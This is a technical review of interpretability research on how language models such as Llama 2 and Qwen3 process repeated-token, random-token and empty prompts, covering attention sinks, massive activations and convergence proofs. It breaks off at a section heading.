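# Degenerate and repeated-token prompts as stress tests of language model internals

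## Repeated, random and empty prompts, and the parts of a model they test

A degenerate prompt is an input to a language model with almost no usable content: one token repeated many times, tokens drawn at random, or no text at all. Researchers use such prompts to study a model's internals because what the model computes on them depends much more on how it is built than on what the text means.

Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published, runs every input through the same 32 layers with the same weights, then outputs a probability for every possible next token. It does this whether the input is an ordinary English sentence, the word "the" repeated 500 times, 64 random tokens, or only the start token that normally comes first. No component checks whether the input contains meaningful text. A researcher can therefore record a full set of activations (the numbers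 that the layers compute along the way) for each input, and a tool that interprets activations will return a result for each. The value of that result depends on how the input affected the computation inside the model, and the repeated word, the random tokens and the lone start token affect it in quite different ways.

### Three kinds of prompt and their variants

A *repeated-token run* is one token repeated many times in a row. A *random-token prompt* is a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) built both to the same length, usually 64 tokens. They sampled every token in the random prompts, but for the repeated runs they sampled one token and copied it. An *empty context* contains no user text, only a start token or the fixed tokens of a chat template, such as the markers that show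 whose turn it is.

Each kind of prompt has variants, and some of them change the result completely. One difference is whether the prompt begins with a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add this token automatically, and others never do. For a model trained without a BOS token, Gu and colleagues used the end-of-sequence token instead.

A run of repeated tokens may also follow a prefix. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 a BOS token, a short prefix and then 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". Asking a chatbot to repeat a word forever creates the same layout and can lead to divergence, a failure in which the model stops repeating the word and produces unrelated text.

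The text before a run of repeated tokens can also affect what the model computes during the run. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V3 a task followed by a row of filler dots. The researchers decoded tokens from the model's internal state at the dots and gave them to a second model to judge. On one task, the judge's first choice was right in 74.6% of 350 examples, but in only 0.6% when the decoded tokens came from a different example. The input as a whole is not a degenerate prompt, because the model was using the dot positions to work on the task, even though the dots look like a repeated-token run.

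"Random" can also mean several things. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which used random strings as control inputs in a training experiment, distinguished several versions. One drew from the vocabulary but left out special tokens and tokens that print as nothing. A stricter one also left out digits and tokens containing words such as "answer" or "solve", which still left 94,309 tokens to draw from. A separate control shuffled the words of real maths questions, keeping every word and number but not their order. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) grouped random keyboard characters with nonsense syllables and empty strings as "neutral" prompts. Typing random characters does not produce a random-token prompt, because a tokenizer tends to cut them into very short fragments, which make up only a small part of the vocabulary.

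### The machinery

The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* describes the stream as a set of lanes, one for each token position, which the parts of the model read from and write to.

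Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes both blocks in the Llama family as adding their output to the old vector to produce the new one. Because blocks only add, a very large number from an early block stays in the vector until a later block adds its opposite.

*Normalisation* rescales the vector to a fixed length before each block. This keeps only the vector's direction, so if one entry is enormous, nearly all the others shrink towards zero. The *feed-forward block* then processes each position separately.

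Only *attention* moves information between positions. Each attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's normalised vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

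where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the residual stream. The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is therefore a weighted average of value vectors, and the query and keys only decide the weights.

Three features of this formula do most of the work on degenerate prompts.

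- The weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to look up still has to put its weight somewhere.
- The sum stops at position $i$. This is the *causal mask*, which keeps every token from using later ones. The first token has only itself to draw on, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head and every layer. If the input is a single BOS token, that is all attention ever does.
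- An average of identical vectors is that same vector. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on three copies of $v$, the result is $v$, and any other weights would give $v$ too.

The formula doesn't take token order into account, so the model needs another way to represent position. Older models such as GPT-2 use *learned absolute positions*, which means they add a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Most recent open models, including the Llama family, use *rotary positions*. They rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so the score of a pair depends on the distance between the two tokens. This method adds nothing to the residual stream.

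How a model encodes position matters more for a run of repeated tokens than it may seem to for ordinary text. 64 copies of "the" start out as 64 different vectors with learned positions, but as identical vectors with rotary positions. Gu and colleagues prove that with rotary positions the vectors stay identical in every layer, provided nothing else comes before them.

Each kind of prompt isolates a different part of a model. A repeated-token run removes the differences between tokens and leaves the model's handling of position. The post *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* applies the same idea analytically by splitting that layer's attention weights into a factor for position and a factor for content. The positional pattern is the one the model would show if every token were the same. A random-token prompt keeps the differences between tokens but removes the grammar,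 topic and recurring names that normally connect them. An empty context removes all the text, leaving only the weights' response to a start token or a template.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks come up in almost every study of these prompts. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so the sink receives the weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

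The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted models to process very long texts while storing only the most recent tokens. When they dropped the opening tokens of a book, Llama 2 13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their wording. They also proposed the explanation about surplus weight, which is still an interpretation. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add to the definition that a sink must contribute little information as well as receive high attention. That condition is hard to apply to a run of "the", where no token is more informative than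 any other.

A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few channels (fixed entries of the vector) of one token's residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

In Llama 2 7B they found at most four such values among roughly 40,000 in a short sentence. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. All were in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two phenomena usually occur at the same tokens, and the way the first token acquires its extreme values explains much of this overlap.

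Researchers usually compare the strength of sinks across inputs using the *sink rate*, the share of attention heads whose average attention to a given token exceeds a threshold, often 0.3. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) measured it at the first position of 64-token passages of ordinary Wikipedia text. For Mistral 7B, the sink rate was 0.98 with a BOS token in front and 0.03 without one. The BOS token made almost no difference for Llama 2 7B, which had a sink rate of 0.93 either way.

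They also tested repeated-token runs without a BOS token. When every token was the same, the sink rate at the first token was 0 in all five models. Putting one different token at the first, second or third position raised the rate to between 0.68 and 0.80 in the two Llama models. The same change had a much weaker effect in Mistral 7B and almost none in Pythia 1B, a small research model.

A different token can easily end up at the front of a run by accident. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), source code from a library for reading out activations, warns that many tokenizers treat "hello" and " hello" with a leading space as different tokens, so typing "the the the" may produce one odd token followed by a run. The library also puts a BOS token in front by default, even for models trained without one. If a paper reports results for "repeated tokens"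 without saying how the input began, readers can't tell whether it tested a pure run or a run with a different token in front, and in the Llama models those give nearly opposite readings.

### Regime or noise

This section uses *interpretability method* broadly, for any procedure that turns internal activations into a claim about what the model is doing. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes a typical one, which records activations at each layer on 30 questions that need a stored fact and 30 that need reasoning, then looks for the components that separate the two. Switching off the components associated with recall cut factual accuracy and left reasoning unaffected, so the distinction has some causal support on the paper's own material. The same pipeline would also run on 500 copies of "the", but neither "recall" nor "reasoning" describes what the model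 is doing there, and the method has no other label.

Researchers must decide whether a method should treat the internal state that such an input produces as a *distinct regime* or as noise. A distinct regime recurs across samples, differs from the internal state that ordinary text produces, and has an identifiable cause in the model. Noise is variation with no such cause, which researchers can average out or discard.

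Nobody built or trained these methods for such inputs, so a strange reading may reflect the method more than the model. That is a reason to suspect noise, but filtering out strange-looking values as outliers can discard something the model depends on. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the same values to their usual averages, performance barely changed.

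There has been a similar argument about what models write. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examined garbled, repetitive output, which earlier studies had often discarded. Such output made up 6.8% of all the generated texts, with a rate of 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Random decoding errors can't easily explain such a large difference between model families. The finding concerns outputs, though, and doesn't establish what internal state a degenerate input produces.

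The early evidence for a distinct regime is stronger for repeated tokens than for random ones. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compared natural text with repeated tokens in Qwen3 4B and BLOOM, two models that encode position differently, and found that every position in a run of repeated tokens behaves like a sink token. This looks like a regime because it recurs and has a plausible cause. In Llama 2 7B, Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate at the first token of 92% for natural text, 90% for random tokens and 0% for repeated tokens. A method that relied on this rate would detect repeated tokens but mistake random tokens for ordinary text. For a lone BOS token, the sink rate is always 100% because every head has only that token to attend to, so it gives no information about the model.

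## How the first token gets extreme activations, and what an empty context contains

The residual stream of a lone BOS token gives information about the model, but its sink rate does not. In the Llama and Qwen families, a few channels of the residual stream jump to hundreds or thousands of times their ordinary size in an early layer, keep those values through most of the network, and fall back just before the output. The same token at the start of a long document goes through the same computation, because the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting it. Findings about first tokens in ordinary text therefore also apply to an empty context.

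### From a fixed map to an extreme value

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced this process in seven Llama and Qwen models. They count each layer as two blocks, an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks.

Because the first token attends only to itself, queries and keys drop out of the calculation, and each head simply passes on the token's own value vector. If $x$ is the token's normalised vector, written as a row, the whole attention block reduces to one matrix multiplication:

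$$\sum_{h} x\,W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)} = x\,W_{VO}$$

The matrix $W_{VO}$ depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The first token's attention output contains only one value vector, a condition called *value-non-mixing*. Later tokens receive a mix of many value vectors, and the mix changes with the context.

Over the first few layers, the fixed map turns the first token's vector towards one direction, and a feed-forward block then amplifies the component along it. In these models, each feed-forward neuron $i$ computes the dot products of $x$ with a "gate" vector $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$. It applies SiLU, a smooth function, to the gate product and multiplies the result by the up product. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then adds its output, multiplied by a weight $w_{ki}$, to each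 channel $k$ of the residual stream.

For tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues observed that SiLU changed the gate values very little. Leaving it out turns the block's output in channel $k$ into a quadratic form:

$$F_k(x)\approx\sum_i w_{ki}\,(x\cdot g_i)(x\cdot u_i)=x\,S_k\,x^{\top},\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i^{\top}u_i+u_i^{\top}g_i)$$

For most channels, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. For a *spike channel*, one of the few channels in which massive activations appear, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Keeping only that eigenvalue and its unit eigenvector $s$ gives $F_k(x)\approx\lambda_k(x\cdot s)^2$. Normalisation fixes the length of $x$ at $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of channels in the residual stream. The dot product is that length times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between $x$ and $s$,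 so

$$F_k(x)\approx\lambda_k\big(\sqrt{D}\cos\theta\big)^2=\lambda_k\,D\cos^2\theta$$

In Llama 2 7B, $D$ is 4,096. A vector in a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 with $s$, which gives an output of about $\lambda_k$. A vector exactly along $s$ gives 4,096 times as much, so small differences in direction produce large differences in the size of the output.

The spike channels of a model share nearly the same $s$, so they always reach extreme values together. The ratio between them hardly varies because the common factor $D\cos^2\theta$ cancels, leaving only the ratio of their eigenvalues.

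Sun and colleagues could also find the spike channels from the weights alone. The matrices behind those channels are exceptionally large, and only in the blocks that create or cancel massive activations. This is due to a few neurons that have unusually large output weights into the spike channels and nearly parallel gate and up vectors. A neuron in an early layer that writes the massive activation this way is called a *sink neuron*.

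After a block writes the extreme value, blocks in the middle of the network typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth of its size. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add a value of the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the token's vector to its normal range.

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that create the extreme values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
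| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In these five models, only feed-forward blocks create the extreme values, but several of the blocks that cancel them are attention blocks. In Qwen3 14B, the only cancelling block is number 79, an attention block. The quadratic form describes feed-forward blocks, so it can't explain how the values disappear in that model.

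*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but does not explain why. It mainly studies Qwen3 4B. In the larger Qwen3 8B, the blocks that cancel the massive activations are in exactly the last two layers. A block that cancels a huge value must produce a huge output, so the late activations may be part of the cancellation.

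The algebra doesn't guarantee that a token will line up with $s$, because different tokens enter the model with different vectors and the feed-forward blocks they pass through aren't linear. The evidence that nearly all tokens do line up comes from Sun and colleagues, who put every vocabulary item at the first position. In the two Qwen2.5 models, 98.4% of items acquired massive activations there, compared with 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The three Llama models fell in between. The same items rarely acquired such values at later positions.

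The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had barely moved from their random initial values. Llama 2 7B has 113 exceptions and Qwen2.5 7B has 2,477. About one in 60 random-token prompts drawn from Qwen2.5 7B's full vocabulary would start with an exception, and an experimenter who didn't know this could mistake the result for an effect of randomness.

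Full stops and line breaks can also get extreme activations, but in a different way. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens leave the early normalisation steps with unusually large vectors, which leads many heads to put most of their attention weight on the token itself. The token is then almost as isolated as a first token, and the same fixed map acts on it. If this is right, isolation causes the extreme activations, and the first position merely guarantees isolation. Researchers can test this by forcing a later token to attend only to itself.

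### Disagreements about the trigger

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, object to the step that leaves SiLU out of the formula. They compared the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the two sets of values would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 1. Llama 2 7B came closest, with 0.97 and 0.81, and is the only one they accept as roughly meeting the condition. QwQ 32B had 0.30 and 0.12, and Qwen2.5 1.5B had 0.23 and 0.16. Sun and colleagues had derived their formula for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in the details, so the objection limits how far the formula applies but doesn't refute it for Llama 2 7B.

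Mao and colleagues trace the trigger to a single channel in the input of the amplifying block. They fed Llama 3.2 1B sequences of five random tokens with no BOS token. In their main example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values between -2 and 2 in every other channel. The next four tokens had values between -0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none developed massive activations.

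To test whether channel 894 was responsible for the massive activations, researchers replaced the block's token inputs with random numbers, a few of them very large. Moving the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not. Drawing the numbers from distributions with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

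Their analysis also gives quadratic growth, but without the disputed assumption. As the value $c$ in the gating channel grows, the outputs of neurons with a negative gate weight on that channel approach zero. In the other neurons, the gate and up projections both grow in proportion to $c$, so their product, and hence the block's output, grows as $c^2$. One neuron dominates this output almost completely in Llama 3.2 1B, while two or three share that role in the other five models. In both accounts, a few neurons write to the spike channels. The accounts differ on whether those neurons respond to a direction spread over many channels or to one particular channel.

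An intervention by Mao and colleagues complicates the single-channel version. They ran ten ordinary sentences, overwrote the first token's gating channel with different values, and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. With the channel's original value of about 8.8, the share was 0.89. It dropped to about 0.46 when they set the channel to -7.5 or below, but stayed near 0.89 for any value above -2.5, including zero.

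Later tokens have values near zero in this channel and don't spike, so the channel's value alone can't explain why the first token differs. Either other parts of the first token's vector help trigger the amplifier, or the sink persists with a much weaker spike. A strongly negative value in the channel can switch the sink off, but the experiment doesn't show that a large positive value is necessary.

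Shi and colleagues trace the extreme activations to a single layer and attribute them to both normalisation and the feed-forward block there. Normalisation includes multiplying each channel by a learned scale. Sun and colleagues fold these scales into the weight matrices that follow, so $S_k$ includes their effect, while Shi and colleagues keep them separate. In Qwen3 4B, the scales enlarge the first token's vector about as much as any other token's until layer 7, where they enlarge it far more because its largest entries fall in channels with large scales. The two papers largely describe the same multiplication but attribute it to different components.

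The "single layer" in the title is a slight overstatement. When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block from the critical layer, the first token still had high values in the middle layers, though they faded in deeper ones. When they removed the normalisation step, a much smaller spike remained. Sun and colleagues also found amplifying blocks in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5 7B, while Shi and colleagues list only layer 4.

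The papers agree on layer 7 for Qwen3 8B. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, Shi and colleagues give layer 6 or 7, whereas Mao and colleagues found the spike in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on a Llama of that size. Different criteria may explain part of the gap. Mao and colleagues look for the first feed-forward output above a fixed threshold, and Shi and colleagues note that in Llama 3.1 the values keep growing from layer to layer.

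The LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* compares GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-2 small has no gates in its feed-forward blocks, so the quadratic form above doesn't apply to it, yet one early feed-forward block drives channel 447 of its first token to around 3,000. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the value builds up gradually over all the layers. The post speculates that the extra normalisation step after each Gemma block limits how much each block can add.

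These differences matter when someone uses the spike to recognise a type of input, because a detector tuned to a jump at one layer would miss the spike in Gemma. The cause is well established for Llama and Qwen models, where researchers can identify the layer, the channels and often the neurons responsible.

### How the extreme value becomes a sink

Attention blocks receive only normalised vectors, so a huge value doesn't attract attention through its raw size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, with 2,000 in one, 1,000 in another and 0.2 in all the rest. Normalisation turns these values into about 57, 29 and 0.006, so in effect only the two large channels remain. In an ordinary vector with 0.2 in every channel, normalisation would turn each value into 1.

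Since the ratio between spike channels is nearly fixed, tokens with massive activations all end up with nearly the same normalised vector. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that such tokens had clearly different vectors before the amplifying block, but that the cosine similarity between them approached 1.0 after it. Shi and colleagues found the same constancy in Qwen3 4B across question answering, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, with inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token's vector always spiked at the same layer, then kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle of the network.

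A constant vector gives a constant key. In Llama 2 7B, the keys of these tokens occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. Heads that form a sink have learned queries closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens, so the sink gets the largest attention weight regardless of the text. In heads without a sink, the fixed key has no such advantage, and attention depends on the content.

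Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much smaller in norm than those of other tokens. Other things being equal, a smaller key gives a lower attention score, but the first token's key still gets a high score because the angle between it and the queries is small. Gu and colleagues compare the key's effect to that of a built-in bias.

*the curious case of the bos token* tests the link directly in GPT-2 small. Raising the normalised value in channel 447 by 0.1 increased attention to the BOS token in 99.9% of cases across all heads and later positions in layers 4 to 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect. The measurement used one ten-word prompt, but queries from a longer story had a similar alignment.

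The sink's short value vector is just as important. When a head puts nearly all its attention weight on the sink, its output is close to that vector, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

### What the sink may be for

Because the sink's value vector is small, a head can place surplus attention there with little effect on its output. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and they argue that the sink reduces the influence of distant text when only the last few words matter.

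They tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard model, 46% of heads formed a sink. Only 13% did when the training loss left out roughly the first 1,000 positions of each sequence, so that the model never had to predict from a short context. This is good evidence that training on short contexts encourages sinks, but less direct evidence about what any particular head uses its sink for.

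A related proposal is that sinks slow over-mixing, in which attention replaces each token's own information with averages. After dozens of layers, the tokens could become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves its token almost unchanged. The LessWrong post credits the idea to a 2025 paper by Barbero and colleagues. *why do llms attend to first token*, an online summary of that work, describes a proof that sinks limit how much a change to one token can affect the others. By the same argument, deeper models and longer contexts need stronger sinks. The summary also describes heads that attend to the BOS token by default and do something else only when a specific pattern, such as an apostrophe, appears.

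*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extends this argument to the extreme values. It argues that these massive activations work with attention sinks to prevent excessive mixing, and disputes the common view that they exist mainly to attract attention.

Both explanations treat the sink as nearly inert. *Attention Sinks*, a NeurIPS paper, proposes a more active role that it calls "catch, tag, release". A group of tokens attends to the same sink, each picks up the same added direction in its vector, and later layers use that direction to find the group again. Probes on these tags could recover meaningful information, such as whether a statement was true. This can be consistent with a small, constant value vector, because even if every tag is identical, which tokens carry one can still be informative. However,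 probes show only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

A trained model relies on the vector at the sink, whichever of these roles is the main one. Shi and colleagues took a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and blanked out the largest channels of the first token's vector where it enters attention. Accuracy on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%. When they instead chose the channels by the size of the learned normalisation scales, accuracy was 87.5%. They read this as evidence that models benefit from a slightly less rigid sink, but the gain is only 0.8 percentage points, far smaller than the drop in the first test.

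### A context with nothing in it

None of these functions applies when the context contains a single token. The head has no surplus attention to place, since it can attend only to that token, and there are no other tokens to mix with or tag. The extreme values still appear, and they are just as extreme as in a long document. Their formation must therefore depend on the weights and the token's isolation, not on whether a sink would be useful for that input.

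Later tokens can't influence the first, so the vocabulary probe's result for a token in the first position also holds for that token alone. The probe therefore covers 32,000 one-token inputs for Llama 2 7B, of which 31,887 produce massive activations. A BOS token by itself is another one-token input. Its internal state is extreme compared with that of the average token in a text, but ordinary for a first token.

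Rerunning a model on an empty context does not help decide whether that context is a distinct regime. An input made of one fixed token produces the same activations on every run, apart from rounding, so all the runs amount to one sample. To learn something from repetition, a researcher has to vary the token, as the probe does. The pattern that recurs is then the state of an isolated token, which an empty context shares with the first position of every ordinary prompt. A method that flags a lone BOS token as unusual should therefore also flag the first token of a news article.

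The model's next-token prediction at the first position is rarely of interest in ordinary text, but it is the only output when the context contains just a start token. This prediction is a fixed probability distribution, so any variety in the generated text comes from random sampling. If the model was trained with a BOS token before each document, the training objective pushes this distribution towards how often each token begins a training document. Later training as a chatbot can change the distribution.

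The late cancellation also matters here, because the model makes its prediction from this one token's final vector. If the extreme values were still in place, the last normalisation step would shrink nearly everything else in that vector, and almost any start token would lead to much the same prediction.

Once the model has sampled one token, its context is no longer empty. The second position can attend to two tokens, the usual attention sink is in place, and the model is continuing its own text from then on. Only the first step of a story written "from nothing" therefore reflects the empty state. The story's topic and style can reveal something about the training data and the sampling method, but very little about how the model processes an isolated token.

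Some models, including Qwen3 4B, have no BOS token. A model can't compute anything from an input with no tokens, so the researcher must supply a substitute, such as the end-of-sequence token. The choice should hardly matter in the middle layers, where nearly every first token ends up with the same normalised vector. But it can affect the activations before the amplifying block and after the cancelling one, so two studies of "the empty context" in Qwen3 that use different substitutes may report similar internal states but quite different predictions.

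If a real text starts without the BOS token, whichever token comes first usually takes over its role. Mao and colleagues saw this with random first tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, and Shi and colleagues with ordinary text in Qwen3 4B. In Mistral 7B, however, Kiya and colleagues found that the sink almost disappeared without the BOS token. This may be because a model that always sees the same token first in training can tie the sink to that token as well as to the position. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a model trained with the BOS token always present, whose performance collapsed when the token was removed. Mistral may not have been trained this way, but the result shows that position alone doesn't determine the sink in every model.

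A chat template without a user message still contains several tokens, and only the first is isolated. Each later token can also attend to the ones before it, and the template's tokens carry information, such as whose turn comes next. Many templates contain line breaks, which can develop massive activations of their own. Some also insert a default system message, in which case the context contains ordinary text and isn't degenerate.

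The template is still a fixed input, so it gives the same activations every time, but they now differ considerably between positions. Averaging the raw residual stream over the positions would hide these differences. One token with a value of 2,000 in a spike channel outweighs twenty others with values near 0.2, so the average for the "empty" chat would be little more than a scaled-down copy of the first token's vector.

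## Why a long run of one token is processed like a first token

A first token gets massive activations because it can attend only to itself, so attention returns only its own value vector. In a long run of one token, nearly the same thing happens at many positions. Each copy can also attend to earlier copies, but their value vectors match its own, so attending to them adds no new information.

How closely a copy resembles a first token depends on what comes before the run. If nothing comes before it, and the model uses rotary or other relative positions, every copy has exactly the same residual stream as the first. If a BOS token or a few words come before it, the copies only approach the state of a first token as the run gets longer. In a chatbot request, something always comes before the run, but in laboratory tests often nothing does.

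### A run with nothing before it

Gu and colleagues prove the exact case one layer at a time. With rotary positions, all copies of a token begin as the same vector. Normalisation and the value matrix act on each position separately, which means that all copies also have the same value vector $v$. The attention output of copy $t$, before the output matrix, is therefore

$$\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}\,v=v\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}=v$$

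Rotation changes the attention weights but not the values, so attention outputs $v$ for every copy. The feed-forward block also treats every copy identically, so all copies enter the next layer as the same vector. The same argument applies to every later layer.

The proof also covers models with no position encoding and models that adjust attention scores by distance, such as BLOOM, which uses a scheme called ALiBi. It doesn't cover GPT-2, which uses learned positions.

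The final vectors are identical too, so the model cannot count the copies. Apart from rounding errors, it makes the same next-token prediction after 500 copies as after one. Every copy also has whatever massive activations the first copy has.

This doesn't make every copy an attention sink. If all tokens have the same advantage, none of them stands out. Gu and colleagues show that with no position encoding, the $t$-th copy gives each of the $t$ available tokens a weight of exactly $1/t$. With ALiBi, the first copy gets the least weight because it is furthest away. With rotary positions, if attention scores stay between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, no copy can receive more than

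$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

For $\xi=2$, the limit is 46% at the 64th copy and 5% at the 1,000th, and the actual shares can be far smaller. This explains how the sink rate at the first token can be zero in a run where that token has massive activations.

Measurements agree with the proof. *Attention Needs to Focus* compared the opening of a fairy tale ("Once upon a time...") with 15 copies of the word "sink" in Qwen3 4B, which uses rotary positions, and in BLOOM. The table gives the lengths of the query, key and value vectors.

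| Model and vector | First word, "Once" | Other 14 tokens of the tale | All 15 copies of "sink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, query | 1.46 | 6.07 to 8.20 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3 4B, key | 3.07 | 4.37 to 5.78 | 3.05 to 3.07 |
| Qwen3 4B, value | 0.46 | 2.61 to 4.75 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM, query | 6.12 | 7.48 to 9.26 | 6.10 |
| BLOOM, key | 13.00 | 13.55 to 15.74 | 12.98 |
| BLOOM, value | 0.15 | 4.97 to 8.75 | 0.13 |

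The proof explains why the copies match each other, but not why they also match "Once", a different word. They match "Once" because nearly all first tokens in these models end up with the same normalised vector. The tiny differences between copies in Qwen3 4B are about the size expected from low-precision arithmetic.

*Attention Needs to Focus* reports the same flattening for the hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. In the fairy tale, the hidden state of "Once" has a length of 7.2 in Qwen3 4B, compared with 14.2 to 17.7 for the other tokens. In BLOOM its length is 37.6, compared with 39.6 to 48.6 for the others. A first token with massive activations should have by far the longest vector, so the Qwen3 measurements were probably taken before the amplifying layer or after normalisation. They are still useful for comparing positions, but they don't measure the massive activations.

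### A run after a prefix

Suppose ten ordinary tokens come before the run and a head spreads its attention evenly. The prefix receives 50% of the last copy's attention after 10 copies, 9% after 100, and 1% after 1,000. As this share shrinks, the last copy's attention output approaches its own value vector.

Yona and colleagues prove this as a theorem. In a sequence of $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, the vector of the last copy converges, as $n$ grows, to the vector that $x$ would have as the only token in the input. The theorem applies to position encodings that act only on queries and keys and have a bounded effect, which includes rotary positions. It doesn't cover ALiBi, whose distance penalty has no upper limit, but that penalty should reduce the distant prefix's weight even faster.

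The proof for one layer starts with a limit on any single attention weight. If the largest and smallest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight, because at least $n$ tokens share the total. Now write $\alpha_j$ for the weight on prefix token $j$, $v_j$ for its value vector and $v$ for the value vector of the copies. The copies share all the weight that the prefix doesn't have, so the last copy's attention output is

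$$\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j+\Big(1-\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j\Big)v$$

The output for $x$ alone is just $v$. Subtracting it leaves only the prefix terms. If no value vector is longer than $r$, then

$$\Big\|\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j(v_j-v)\Big\|\le\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Doubling the run's length halves this bound. The feed-forward block is continuous, so it can enlarge the remaining difference by at most a constant factor, and the difference still goes to zero.

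Yona and colleagues extend the result to any number of layers by induction. Their written proof covers only the last copy from one layer to the next, but attention in the second layer also depends on the earlier copies. The first few of these are still far from the lone-token state, because much of their attention went to the prefix. The theorem still holds, because the weight on any fixed number of early copies shrinks toward zero as the run grows, as it does for the prefix, and the later copies are already close to the limit. But the error bound in the second layer then shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, slightly more slowly than $1/n$.

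None of this determines how many copies a real model needs, because the constants can be enormous. The factor $e^{\delta}$ is one reason. If a head scores a single prefix token 5 points above the copies, that token counts as much as $e^5\approx148$ of them. It still has 60% of the weight after 100 copies and 13% after 1,000. The output of the amplifying feed-forward block also depends steeply on the direction of its input, so a small leftover from the prefix can change that output substantially.

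The theorem shows only that the last copy's representation approaches that of the lone token as the run grows. Whether sinks or massive activations appear depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, nearly every vocabulary item develops massive activations when it comes first, so a long enough run of nearly any token should develop them too.

Yona and colleagues checked the first step of the convergence with their 500-copy runs in Llama 2 7B. They compared the first attention layer's output in these runs with its output for the same word alone, without a BOS token. The two outputs became visibly closer after fairly few copies. As the number of copies increased, the length of the residual stream vector after the second layer also rose towards that of the BOS token.

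### The neurons behind it

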